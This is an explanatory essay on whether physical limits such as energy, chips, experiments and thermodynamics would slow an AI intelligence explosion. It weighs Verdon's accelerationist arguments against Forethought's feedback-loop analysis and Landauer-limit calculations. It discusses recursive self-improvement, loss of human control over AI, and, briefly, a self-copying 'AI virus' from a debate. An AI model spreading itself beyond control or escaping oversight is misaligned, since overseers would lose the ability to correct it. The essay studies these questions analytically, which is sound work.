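# Physical limits, bottlenecks and "intelligence is not magic": the accelerationist case against an intelligence explosion

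## What an intelligence explosion is, and the physical objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps getting faster. The idea dates from the 1960s, and much of the present concern about losing control of AI depends on it. If several years of progress arrived within a few months, governments, companies and safety researchers would have little time to notice and fix problems. A common objection is that research takes electricity, chips and experiments as well as intelligence, and a smarter researcher still has to wait for them. Effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development, often make this objection, but many of its best versions come from economists and AI researchers outside their movement.

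### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

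Good's essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) proposed a practical route that started with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the level of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". By an "explosive" development Good meant one far faster than any science had ever seen, and he guessed that it would come in 1978. He also considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling and thought it probably did not. An editor of the volume was less sure and added an early form of the objection in a note, which said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long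 time to make headway.

Good's premises support the conclusion that a better machine is possible, but they don't establish how much better it would be, how long it would take to design or what it would cost to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the argument as a repeating process in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Writers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The paper applies the term even when the loop only speeds up progress by a fixed factor or the gains soon stop. An explosion is therefore one of several possible outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

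Definitions of an intelligence explosion also differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term only for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical idealisation. GovAI, in its summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines it more weakly, as years of AI progress happening in months or less. Any physicist would reject the infinite version, but that is no reason to doubt that progress could speed up this much.

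*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others, describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. GovAI, in its summary of the paper, estimates that AI could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of a system in parallel. A weak form of the loop already exists. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision.

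### Three feedback loops

Good wrote about machines designing machines and did not distinguish better programs from better hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops that could each be self-reinforcing.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, the training data and the adjustments made after the main training run. This is the classic scenario, and it could run on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. Better chips then train better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots increase the number of chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories. The extra chips train AI that designs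 better robots.

Each loop is slower than the one before because more of it is physical work. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and adjusting it afterwards takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology into existing factories and then printing a stock of chips takes many months. Building a new factory takes years. Forethought also expects automation to arrive in the same order. AI companies can record their own staff's work and train models on it. Training data and automatic feedback are harder to get for chip research, because it relies on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice and its experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has progressed slowly.

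| Loop | What AI would have to automate | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
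| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy |

The estimates come from Forethought, which calls them very rough. The last column gives effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On recent trends, 12 orders of magnitude would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Each percentage is for a single loop, given that AI has already automated it, and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation or war.

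Loops with longer delays are more likely to accelerate. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then takes less time. The evidence puts software close to that threshold. The evidence for chips is stronger. Each past doubling of hardware research brought roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although counting only intellectual work would lower that figure. The case for production is the simplest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design pushes the loop over the threshold, unless scarce raw materials hold it back.

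An objection to one loop may therefore not apply to another. A shortage of factories does not affect a software loop that runs on existing chips. If researchers ran out of good ideas for algorithms, the software loop would stall, but the two hardware loops would continue more slowly. Forethought describes a "gradual" scenario of this kind, in which the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves, and all three loops together begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, then speed up over time. Sceptics of sudden change would be right in that scenario, but an explosion could still happen.

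### Effective accelerationism and the speed of takeoff

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological growth. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its introduction to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous account Beff Jezos. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company Extropic develops computing hardware for AI, runs that account. In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous author, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which grounds the movement in thermodynamics. The *Notes* argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive ways of doing so. They also favour varied, competing markets and regard society as too chaotic for regulators to steer from above. The speed of takeoff, the passage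 from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, matters to the movement because competition can discipline the leading company only while rivals and open-source developers stay close behind it. In a fast takeoff, lasting days to months, one company might pull far ahead before the market could correct it. When asked about this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon answered in part that he doubted takeoff would be fast.

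People who worry about AI risk care about speed for a related reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI capable of speeding up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Decisions about new weapons, concentrated power and the status of digital minds would then come in quick succession, and many would be hard to reverse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that capabilities may speed up relative to safety research and to deliberation inside the company. A slower takeoff would ease these worries without removing them, so it matters to both camps whether physical constraints would slow it.

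### Four objections that are easy to confuse

The claim that "intelligence needs hardware" can refer to at least four different objections, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

An *ultimate physical limit* is a bound that the laws of nature place on any machine of a given kind. For example, a computer that works by erasing bits must dissipate at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit it erases at room temperature, however well it is engineered. This is called the Landauer limit. Such limits guarantee that an intelligence explosion would end at some point, but their existence doesn't show how far away they are, so it is no reason to expect the explosion to end near human level. Forethought estimates that chip technology is six orders of magnitude away from the Landauer limit.

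*A bottleneck* is an input so scarce that it limits the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs are. If a company had a million automated researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them would be waiting in a queue. Human work can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. If only the second improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress. Unlike a law of nature, a bottleneck can be overcome, because AI may learn the missing tasks or developers may buy more of the scarce input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models how higher output pays for more computing power and data, which may loosen the constraint.

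*Diminishing returns to research* can occur even when nothing is in short supply. Suppose ten automated researchers take a year to double the efficiency of their own software, so that the same chips can then run twenty of them. If the next doubling needs thirty researcher-years, it takes eighteen months and progress slows. If it needs fifteen, it takes nine months and progress accelerates. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, since the first doubling needed only ten researcher-years. The sceptic therefore has to show that returns diminish faster than the workforce grows, not just that they diminish.

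*Delay in using results in the world* is the calendar time needed to put a result into practice. An AI system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years. The effect on AI progress depends largely on whether the delay is part of the feedback loop that improves AI. The time needed to build a chip factory directly slows the chip production loop, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that no developer can speed up such physical steps arbitrarily, so they will dampen self-improvement. A drug trial slows medicine but not AI research, so AI could become far more capable while hospitals looked much as before. Physical law doesn't dictate every long delay. Forethought points out that fruit flies can double in number, brains included, within days, though it concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

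*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models some of these quantities separately. It has one term for the share of a capability gain that returns as research productivity, one for the rising difficulty of improvement at the frontier, and one for the delay before an improvement increases research ability. The model allows for bottlenecks that appear only with growth. Human review, experimental capacity and secure places to run code may be sufficient for a small amount of AI-generated research but too limited for a large amount.

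### Which constraint binds, when, and for how long

Few informed people on either side deny that constraints exist. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet as a critic who expects fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent a rapid escape from human control. Hinton, Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors, who want governments to prepare for an explosion, accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could halt or prevent one, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Axios. They disagree with the sceptics about how strong these constraints are, and GovAI describes preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome them.

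The dispute is therefore about which constraint binds, at what level of capability, and for how long. The binding constraint is the one holding progress back now; other limits may exist but still be far off. The level matters because a loop that stalls just short of human ability poses different problems from one that stalls far above it. Duration matters because a shortage may last only until someone builds more of what is scarce. Forethought's "bumpy" scenario illustrates why both matter. In it, software improves effective compute about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then slows. Hardware becomes the binding constraint only after that burst, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories.

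## What accelerationists have said about takeoff and physical limits

Guillaume Verdon has made the effective accelerationists' most detailed case against a fast takeoff, mostly in two long interviews two and a half years apart. He accepts that AI can help improve AI, but rejects the idea that a human-level system could become vastly superhuman overnight or that its capability could become infinite on a specific date.

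### An exponential without a singularity

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether one company might make a great leap, keep its methods secret and dominate the market. Verdon replied that he expected no "hyperbolic singularity", just "one big exponential". He argued that successful AI adds value to society, so society puts more people, resources and intelligence into research, which makes AI more successful still. He compared this to Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years.

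Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in their doubling times. In exponential growth, capability A grows at a rate proportional to itself, dA/dt = kA, so every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises more than proportionally with A. If dA/dt = kA², for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight years. At that point the equation gives an infinite value for A, which is the singularity that Verdon rejects.

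This still leaves room for a fast takeoff. Verdon gave no doubling time. Ten doublings, which multiply capability about a thousandfold, take twenty years at the pace of Moore's law but ten months if capability doubles every month. Growth could also follow the hyperbolic curve for several doublings and then level off. A company whose capability grew this way could gain the lead that Fridman asked about without breaking any law of physics.

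Verdon returned to the subject in a June 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on Manifold. He said that AI safety advocates had expected human-level AI to improve itself "overnight" because they didn't understand optimisation theory or the thermodynamic limits to computation. He also compared human-level AI to a black hole's horizon, which looks like a singular place from outside, although a person falling through it notices nothing special. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because it results from the choice of coordinates. Verdon thinks that human-level AI similarly looks like a singularity because people chart intelligence along human dimensions. Beyond that level, AI would still have to master the physical skills that robots lack, then biology, and then matter at the quantum scale.

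The analogy supports a smooth transition, but a smooth transition can still be fast. It can also be irreversible. A person who falls smoothly through the horizon can't come back, and Verdon himself called the horizon "the point of no return". People could likewise lose control of AI without noticing any sudden jump.

In his 2023 interview, Verdon expected one continuous exponential. By 2026 he expected a power shortage to hold back AI on present chips for a while, perhaps producing an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then flattens. A different kind of computer would then start the next period of growth. His main fear stayed much the same. He named a huge gap in AI capabilities between companies or countries as the greatest danger, and said Anthropic seemed close to creating a "singleton", a single dominant AI. That is hard to reconcile with a gradual takeoff in which rivals stay close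 behind, unless the gap comes from restricted access rather than faster progress. Verdon does blame regulation and centralisation for much of the danger.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

Verdon, bayeslord and other members of the movement had already debated takeoff with Liron Shapira in a live audio discussion on X in September 2023. Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, considers an AI catastrophe extremely likely. He republished the nearly four-hour recording as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025). The debate opens with foom and the definition of the recursive feedback loop, then moves to mathematical objections based on ergodicity (roughly, whether a process visits all its possible states over time) and eigenvalues (numbers that can show whether a feedback process grows or dies away).

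Bayeslord joined after about an hour, in a part Shapira titled "Why Speed Doesn't Matter", and Verdon joined nine minutes later. The debate moved on to physical knowledge versus internet data, the limits chaos places on prediction, and algorithms versus hardware constraints. Later parts cover a script that bootstraps its own intelligence, a ten-megabyte AI virus, and the delays and usage caps a program faces in the real world. The virus is relevant to the hardware question because a program that small could presumably copy itself onto ordinary computers.

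Shapira wrote these chapter titles himself, so they are weak evidence of what his opponents argued. But they show that the two camps were disputing hardware and delay before Verdon's better-known interview. They also suggest that bayeslord relied less than Verdon did on a slow takeoff, since someone who thinks superintelligent AI would be safe at any speed doesn't need to argue that a bottleneck will slow it down. Shapira attributes a similar view to the whole movement, saying its members think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity because that would be an exception to their rule that accelerating technology always has the highest expected value. This is an opponent's summary and probably uncharitable.

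Shapira's own fears don't require foom either. In 2024 he recorded a commentary on an interview with Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the commentary, *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities in 2024*, he said that the last pieces of superhuman AI might arrive in two months, two years or twenty years, and that he had no special ability to predict which. For him, a bottleneck would delay the outcome but not change it. The delay would matter more to someone who thinks extra time would let people solve the safety problem.

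### Five kinds of constraint

The physical and practical claims in these conversations fall into five groups. Casado is included because he makes two of these claims unusually strongly, though he argues from his career in computer systems rather than from the movement's doctrines.

| Constraint | Speakers | Conclusion | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | Verdon, 2023 and 2026 | Capability cannot become infinite in finite time, and knowledge of the world always has a cost | None |
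| Energy supply | Verdon, 2026 | Progress on present chips will level off for a while | 20 watts for a brain, perhaps a megawatt for an AI cluster |
| Compute | Verdon, 2023 and 2026 | AI cannot make itself superintelligent overnight | 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from new hardware |
| Experimentation | Verdon, 2023; Casado, 2024 | AI will gain control over matter slowly | None |
| Social and engineering friction | Verdon and bayeslord, 2023; Casado, 2024 | No single system can control a complex world, and useful products arrive late | 20 years and almost $100 billion for self-driving cars |

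None of these figures sets a maximum speed for takeoff. Verdon's describe the efficiency of brains and machines, and Casado's describe one industry. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a commentary on Verdon's debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, welcomes Verdon's more civil side but makes the related complaint that he should "talk price", meaning discuss how much of one thing to trade for another, and rely less on physics metaphors.

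### Thermodynamics

Verdon's thermodynamic argument starts from the premise that controlling matter requires predicting how it will behave, which takes information. He told Fridman that acquiring information about the world requires a minimum amount of computation and energy. In his argument, no amount of intelligence removes that requirement, so a system's power over the world can't outgrow the energy and computation it has available for learning about it.

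He added that nothing can use resources outside its light cone, the region that signals travelling at the speed of light can reach. The volume of that region grows with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential in the long run, so even steady exponential growth must eventually slow down. Verdon seemed to accept this, since he described the distant future as a "diagonal" asymptote. His "one big exponential" is best read as a forecast for the period before such limits matter.

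Both arguments rule out infinite capability, but Verdon gave no estimate of how far present machines are from the limits, which physicists can calculate.

In the same interview he repeated the claim, from the movement's founding *Notes*, that thermodynamics favours growth. This is compatible with his view that growth has physical limits, because the claim concerns the direction of change and the limits concern how far it can ultimately go. Neither determines how fast AI will improve over the next ten years.

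### Energy supply and compute

The energy argument is more practical. Today's leading AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which need large amounts of electricity. Verdon said in 2026 that "there's only so many nuclear reactors we can build to power GPUs". If better AI needs more GPUs and the power for them runs short, progress levels off until someone finds a more efficient way to compute.

Verdon illustrated AI's inefficiency by comparing the brain of an exceptionally intelligent person, which runs on 20 watts, with Anthropic's Mythos model, which he guessed, with some hesitation, needs a cluster drawing about a megawatt. That is a ratio of 50,000 to one, but a cluster can serve many users at once, so the gap for a single working system is smaller. He expects AI to close or at least narrow the gap over the next decade.

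He acknowledged that he has a commercial interest in the remedy. His company, Extropic, is developing computers that use thermal fluctuations instead of suppressing them, and he spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If that happened, the same power stations could support 10,000 times as much machine intelligence. The energy bottleneck would then be followed by a very large jump, so it offers little reassurance to people who fear a sudden takeoff.

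On Verdon's account of scientific progress, too, a cap on energy doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion. He told Hsu that the rate of discovery depends on how many highly intelligent systems run in parallel, each of which has strokes of genius at random moments. If the available power is P, and each system needs power w and makes λ discoveries a year on average, together they make λP/w discoveries a year. A shortage of reactors caps P, and Verdon wants to lower w with new hardware. But better algorithms also lower w, without requiring a new power station. If the systems' own discoveries keep reducing w, their number keeps growing on a fixed supply of electricity. The formula also leaves out scarce experiments and the possibility that ideas become harder to find, so it implies that a million systems would make discoveries a million times as fast as one.

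Verdon sees the energy shortage itself as a problem that intelligence could solve. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying that many very able scientists have worked on it without success, and concluded that it needs far more applied intelligence. A sceptic could argue from the same decades of failure that fusion may be held back by a shortage of reactors to experiment on rather than a shortage of intelligence.

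The argument from compute concerns the search for better algorithms. In 2023 Verdon described research as a search algorithm run by the whole of civilisation, which explores more possibilities when more people take part. His later remark about optimisation theory is consistent with this view, although he didn't spell out the reasoning. The strongest version of the argument would be that nobody can find a better AI design by thought alone, because each promising candidate needs a test, and tests use chips and take time. A single system with a limited stock of chips therefore couldn't complete in one night a search that occupies thousands of researchers and large data centres for years.

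This is a good argument against the most sudden form of foom. It is weaker against a takeoff lasting several months, because a better researcher may need fewer tests to find an improvement. Verdon cited no measurements of how far skill can replace computing power.

Verdon, who spent years on quantum machine learning, advised against using quantum computers for ordinary deep learning, even though they might seem to offer AI a sudden gain in computing power. Correcting their errors takes so many resources that he compared it to sending a parcel across a city by way of orbit.

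Verdon also described the chip supply chain as a point of failure, saying that anyone who captured Nvidia, TSMC or ASML could control the field. He was warning about monopoly, not predicting slow progress, but a scarce input can slow the whole industry while giving whoever controls it a large lead.

### Experimentation

Verdon based his argument about experiments on nearly a decade of applying AI to the engineering of matter. He told Fridman that some people expect human-level AI to quickly work out how to manipulate atoms and assemble tiny robots, but "it's much harder than they think". An AI system, he argued, needs many samples of how matter behaves, which must come from nature or from an accurate simulation, and such a simulation is expensive. Even a very intelligent system would therefore have to wait for data before it could control the physical world.

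The claim is plausible, and laboratory evidence can test it. But like the delay of a drug trial, the limit it describes mainly affects what AI can do in the physical world, not how quickly AI can improve its own software. Experiments on algorithms are training runs on computers, so the constraint there is again compute.

Casado defends a more sweeping version. He said in the interview that Shapira discussed, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." To design something new in the physical world, a system must predict what its design will do. If an exact prediction takes as much computation as the events themselves, no computer can predict the result before it happens, and the designer has to build the thing to find out what it does. Shapira understood Casado to mean that superintelligence might not be possible.

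The conclusion is too strong, because useful predictions don't have to be exact. An engineer can design a bridge without simulating every atom. Shapira defines intelligence as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities, and by that definition a system succeeds by ignoring most of the possibilities. Verdon himself cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an AI system that does what no human can do in their head. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, which supports Verdon's more modest claim that prediction needs samples.

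Casado's second argument is that the universe is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare cases make up much of what exists. His example was internet searches. Perhaps 90% of the searches people make are common ones, but most distinct searches are rare. A general-purpose system that enters a new area will therefore meet mostly exceptions, and no single solution handles them all. This is a reason to expect AI to be less reliable in unfamiliar areas, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn to handle exceptions, as people do.

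### Social and engineering friction

Verdon's remaining objections concern organisation. He told Fridman that if 10,000 employees all reported directly to one chief executive, even an AI chief executive would struggle to absorb the information, predict what the company would do and control it. Companies therefore use layers of managers, who each see less of the company and make decisions more often. In 2026 he made the same point about any central authority, which can process information only at a limited rate even if it is very intelligent. If the world is too complex for one controller, a single superintelligence couldn't run it, and many local competitors would adapt faster.

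Fridman replied that Verdon was mostly describing human systems and that AI might fail in ways of its own. Another difficulty is that a limit on one mind isn't a limit on a population of them, since copies of an AI system could divide the work among themselves as a company's staff do. Verdon expects something similar, having predicted that AI would break up into smaller subsystems that communicate and form a larger system.

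Bayeslord made a related argument in a conversation on X in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said that civilisation lies beyond a "complexity frontier", and that rules for controlling it might work for tomorrow or next week but nobody can write rules that will hold for thousands of years. He was arguing against regulation by people who want to make AI safe, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI that tried to plan the future. Verdon made a similar argument when talking to Fridman. He cited chaos theory, in which a small uncertainty grows exponentially with time, to dismiss estimates of the probability of doom. If the future is that hard to predict, there is also little basis for confidence in a slow takeoff.

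In the same 2023 conversation, Verdon cited the statistician Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection improves a population faster when its members vary more in fitness. Verdon applied this to companies, cultures and products. On this view, a single organisation pursuing one approach to AI would progress more slowly than a varied market. This gives some reason to doubt that one secretive company could outpace everyone else, but only if its researchers, human or artificial, explore fewer ideas than its rivals do.

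Casado draws his evidence from the history of engineering. When he arrived at Stanford in the early 2000s, many people thought robotic taxis were close because an autonomous vehicle had succeeded in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. About twenty years and almost $100 billion later, he said in 2024, the unit economics of a self-driving ride (the cost and revenue of a single trip) were still three times worse than Uber's. He inferred that AI would continue the steady progress of the past eighty years, without a sudden jump.

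Shapira objected that this figure was temporary. Drivers account for about 60% of the cost of a ride, so a system that worked without them would soon be cheaper. He agreed that technologies can take ten years longer than people expect, but he pointed out that AI had already overcome many of the obstacles people used to name, such as conversation and image recognition, and asked Casado which one remained. Casado named the general knowledge worker, which he said he had not yet seen. He said this two years ago, and the share of research that AI now completes at Anthropic makes it a weaker basis for a forecast.

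Marc Andreessen, Casado's partner and the co-founder of their firm, did not regard slowness as natural. In the March 2023 conversation, he called himself an unironic accelerationist and argued that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation. He blamed a culture that presumes new things are harmful until someone proves otherwise. On this view, much of the friction comes from people, who could choose to remove it. The more of it accelerationists remove, the less anyone can count on it to slow a takeoff.

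## Arguments from physics: how close are computers and brains to the limits?

Verdon is right that learning about the world always takes some energy. Comparing the minimum energy required with what chips and brains use shows whether thermodynamics slows AI down now or would do so only much later.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit of computer memory can be in one of two states, 0 or 1. To erase it, a computer resets it to a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in, so reducing two possible states to one lowers the memory's entropy. It falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of two, about 0.69. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses,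 which they do by absorbing heat. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased.

Erasing a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, takes at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules. A 20-watt human brain uses that much energy in roughly a billionth of a second. At that minimum, 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second.

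That second figure is an upper bound on what a brain could do, and probably a very loose one. The physicist Jared Kaplan told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy that using such bounds was like using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found them useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much computation a brain performs.

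The limit applies only to steps that destroy information. Adding two numbers and keeping only the total destroys information, because a total of 7 doesn't show whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy per step than the limit. Few people are trying to build one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert said that statistical physicists pay little attention to the idea because they regard it as a non-starter.

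### How far chips are from the limit

To compare a chip with the limit, one has to assume how many bits it must erase in each operation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assumed a chip that works with 8-bit numbers. Multiplication turns two such numbers into one, so it loses 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results, which makes the minimum about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so each operation used about 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly three million times the minimum (about 6.5 orders of magnitude).

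Ten bits is a low estimate, since ordinary circuits discard many intermediate results within a single multiplication. But even if a chip had to erase a thousand bits per operation, the gap would still be a factor of about 35,000.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, takes at least 10¹² joules, or about 280 megawatt-hours, at the 2025 efficiency. At the Landauer limit it would take about 3 × 10⁵ joules, enough to bring a litre of water to the boil. Thermodynamics does set a minimum energy for this computation, but AI companies use millions of times more for other reasons.

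Engineering limits are much closer than the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that current types of chip can become about 200 times more efficient, a little over two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude would need a different kind of hardware. A sceptic can reasonably argue that developing it would take decades, but that argument rests on engineering forecasts, not on the second law of thermodynamics.

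### What Extropic's claims imply

Extropic, Verdon's company, is developing hardware that computes with thermal noise. The Landauer calculation allows the 10,000-fold gain in efficiency that he has spoken of, which would still be about two and a half orders of magnitude short of the limit under the ten-bit assumption. Physics also gives the general idea some support, because a computer can take random numbers from the heat around it without using the energy that erasing a bit requires. The savings in practice would depend on how much of an AI system's work is random sampling. If a tenth of the original energy use went to tasks the new chip didn't improve, the whole system could become at most ten times more efficient, however good the chip was.

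Verdon has a commercial interest in his claim, so it is weak evidence that the saving is achievable, though better evidence of what he believes about the limits. He can't consistently expect a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency and also hold that thermodynamics leaves little room for AI to improve. His argument against an overnight takeoff therefore has to depend on how long new hardware takes to develop and manufacture. If he is right about the hardware, a machine drawing 100 watts, about as much as five human brains, could replace a cluster that draws a megawatt today.

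### Ceilings on learning and on size

A framework proposed in 2026 makes Verdon's premise more precise by measuring intelligence in bits per joule, on two scales. Learning efficiency is how many bits of information a system acquires about its environment for each joule it dissipates. Control efficiency is how many bits of influence its actions have over future states of the world for each joule.

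The limit on learning follows from finite memory. Once a system's memory is full, it has to forget something old to learn something new, and forgetting means erasing bits. If the system gains ΔI bits of information, releases heat Q and its own entropy changes by ΔS, then

ΔI ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2).

A system that runs in a steady cycle ends each cycle, on average, with the same entropy it started with, so ΔS is zero. It can therefore learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at room temperature.

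The result holds only if all the energy is counted, including energy used outside the computer. A computer that received an endless supply of blank memory from outside could appear to learn without using energy, because someone else had already used energy to blank the memory. The same reasoning applies to quantum computers. Their calculations are nearly reversible, but preparing the quantum bits and measuring the result are not. Reversible computing might let a machine perform more operations per joule than the Landauer limit allows an ordinary chip, but it would not let the machine learn more bits per joule over a full cycle.

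This ceiling is extremely high. By one rough estimate, the brain can store ten terabytes, and acquiring that much information takes at least 2 × 10⁻⁷ joules. Over thirty years, a 20-watt brain uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 10¹⁷ times as much. Nearly all of that energy goes to keeping the brain alive, perceiving and thinking, which the bound on stored information doesn't cover. Verdon is right that learning requires some minimum amount of energy, but that minimum is negligible in practice.

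The framework's proposers accept this. They describe current systems as orders of magnitude below the ceiling and conclude only that efficiency can't improve forever. A system could also grow by acquiring more resources instead of using them better, but then the speed of light would limit how quickly its distant parts could coordinate. That limit might prevent a single mind from controlling a galaxy, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't prevent one from gaining a decisive advantage on Earth.

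In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts argues that there is a limit to AI's size. He favours accelerating technology, but his argument rests on physics rather than accelerationist doctrine. He objects that people who imagine a godlike AI consider only what is logically possible. AI runs on physical machines, and if someone kept adding GPUs to a cluster, it would eventually collapse into a black hole. The radius of a ball of servers grows with the cube root of their number, while the radius at which a mass becomes a black hole grows in direct proportion to the mass, so the second must eventually overtake the first. For current servers this happens at about 10³⁷ GPUs, which would weigh roughly 150 million times as much as the Sun.

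GPT-4 trained on about 10⁴ GPUs, 33 orders of magnitude fewer. Roberts concedes that the limit probably makes no practical difference to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an extremely transformative one. It matters only to people who imagine unlimited power. His essay also mentions closer constraints, such as the time signals take to cross a large data centre and the size of silicon transistors, which he estimates can shrink by only another factor of four. These could slow progress within years, but they are engineering problems, and the case for them is less certain than the black hole calculation.

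### Cannell's argument that the brain is nearly optimal

Jacob Cannell, an AI engineer, made a much more forceful version of the physical argument. He argued that if human brains are already close to the physical limits, a machine that matches them will have little room to improve. Cannell wants to make advanced AI benevolent and expects smooth but transformative progress, leading to a singularity in about 2048, so his argument is not an accelerationist one.

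He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety and expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire again, and that each movement wastes energy.

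The speed of takeoff depends partly on how far the brain is from the practical limits. Cannell explains in *Brain Efficiency* that if the gap is six orders of magnitude, hardware could keep improving at recent rates for about two decades after AI matched the brain. An intelligence explosion might produce those improvements in much less time. If the brain is already near the limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvements by the time they match it, so takeoff will be slower.

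Cannell's case that the brain is efficient has three main parts, the first of which is reliability. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), but he argues that a switch using so little energy makes errors almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about once in a hundred times, and reliable computing takes about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit.

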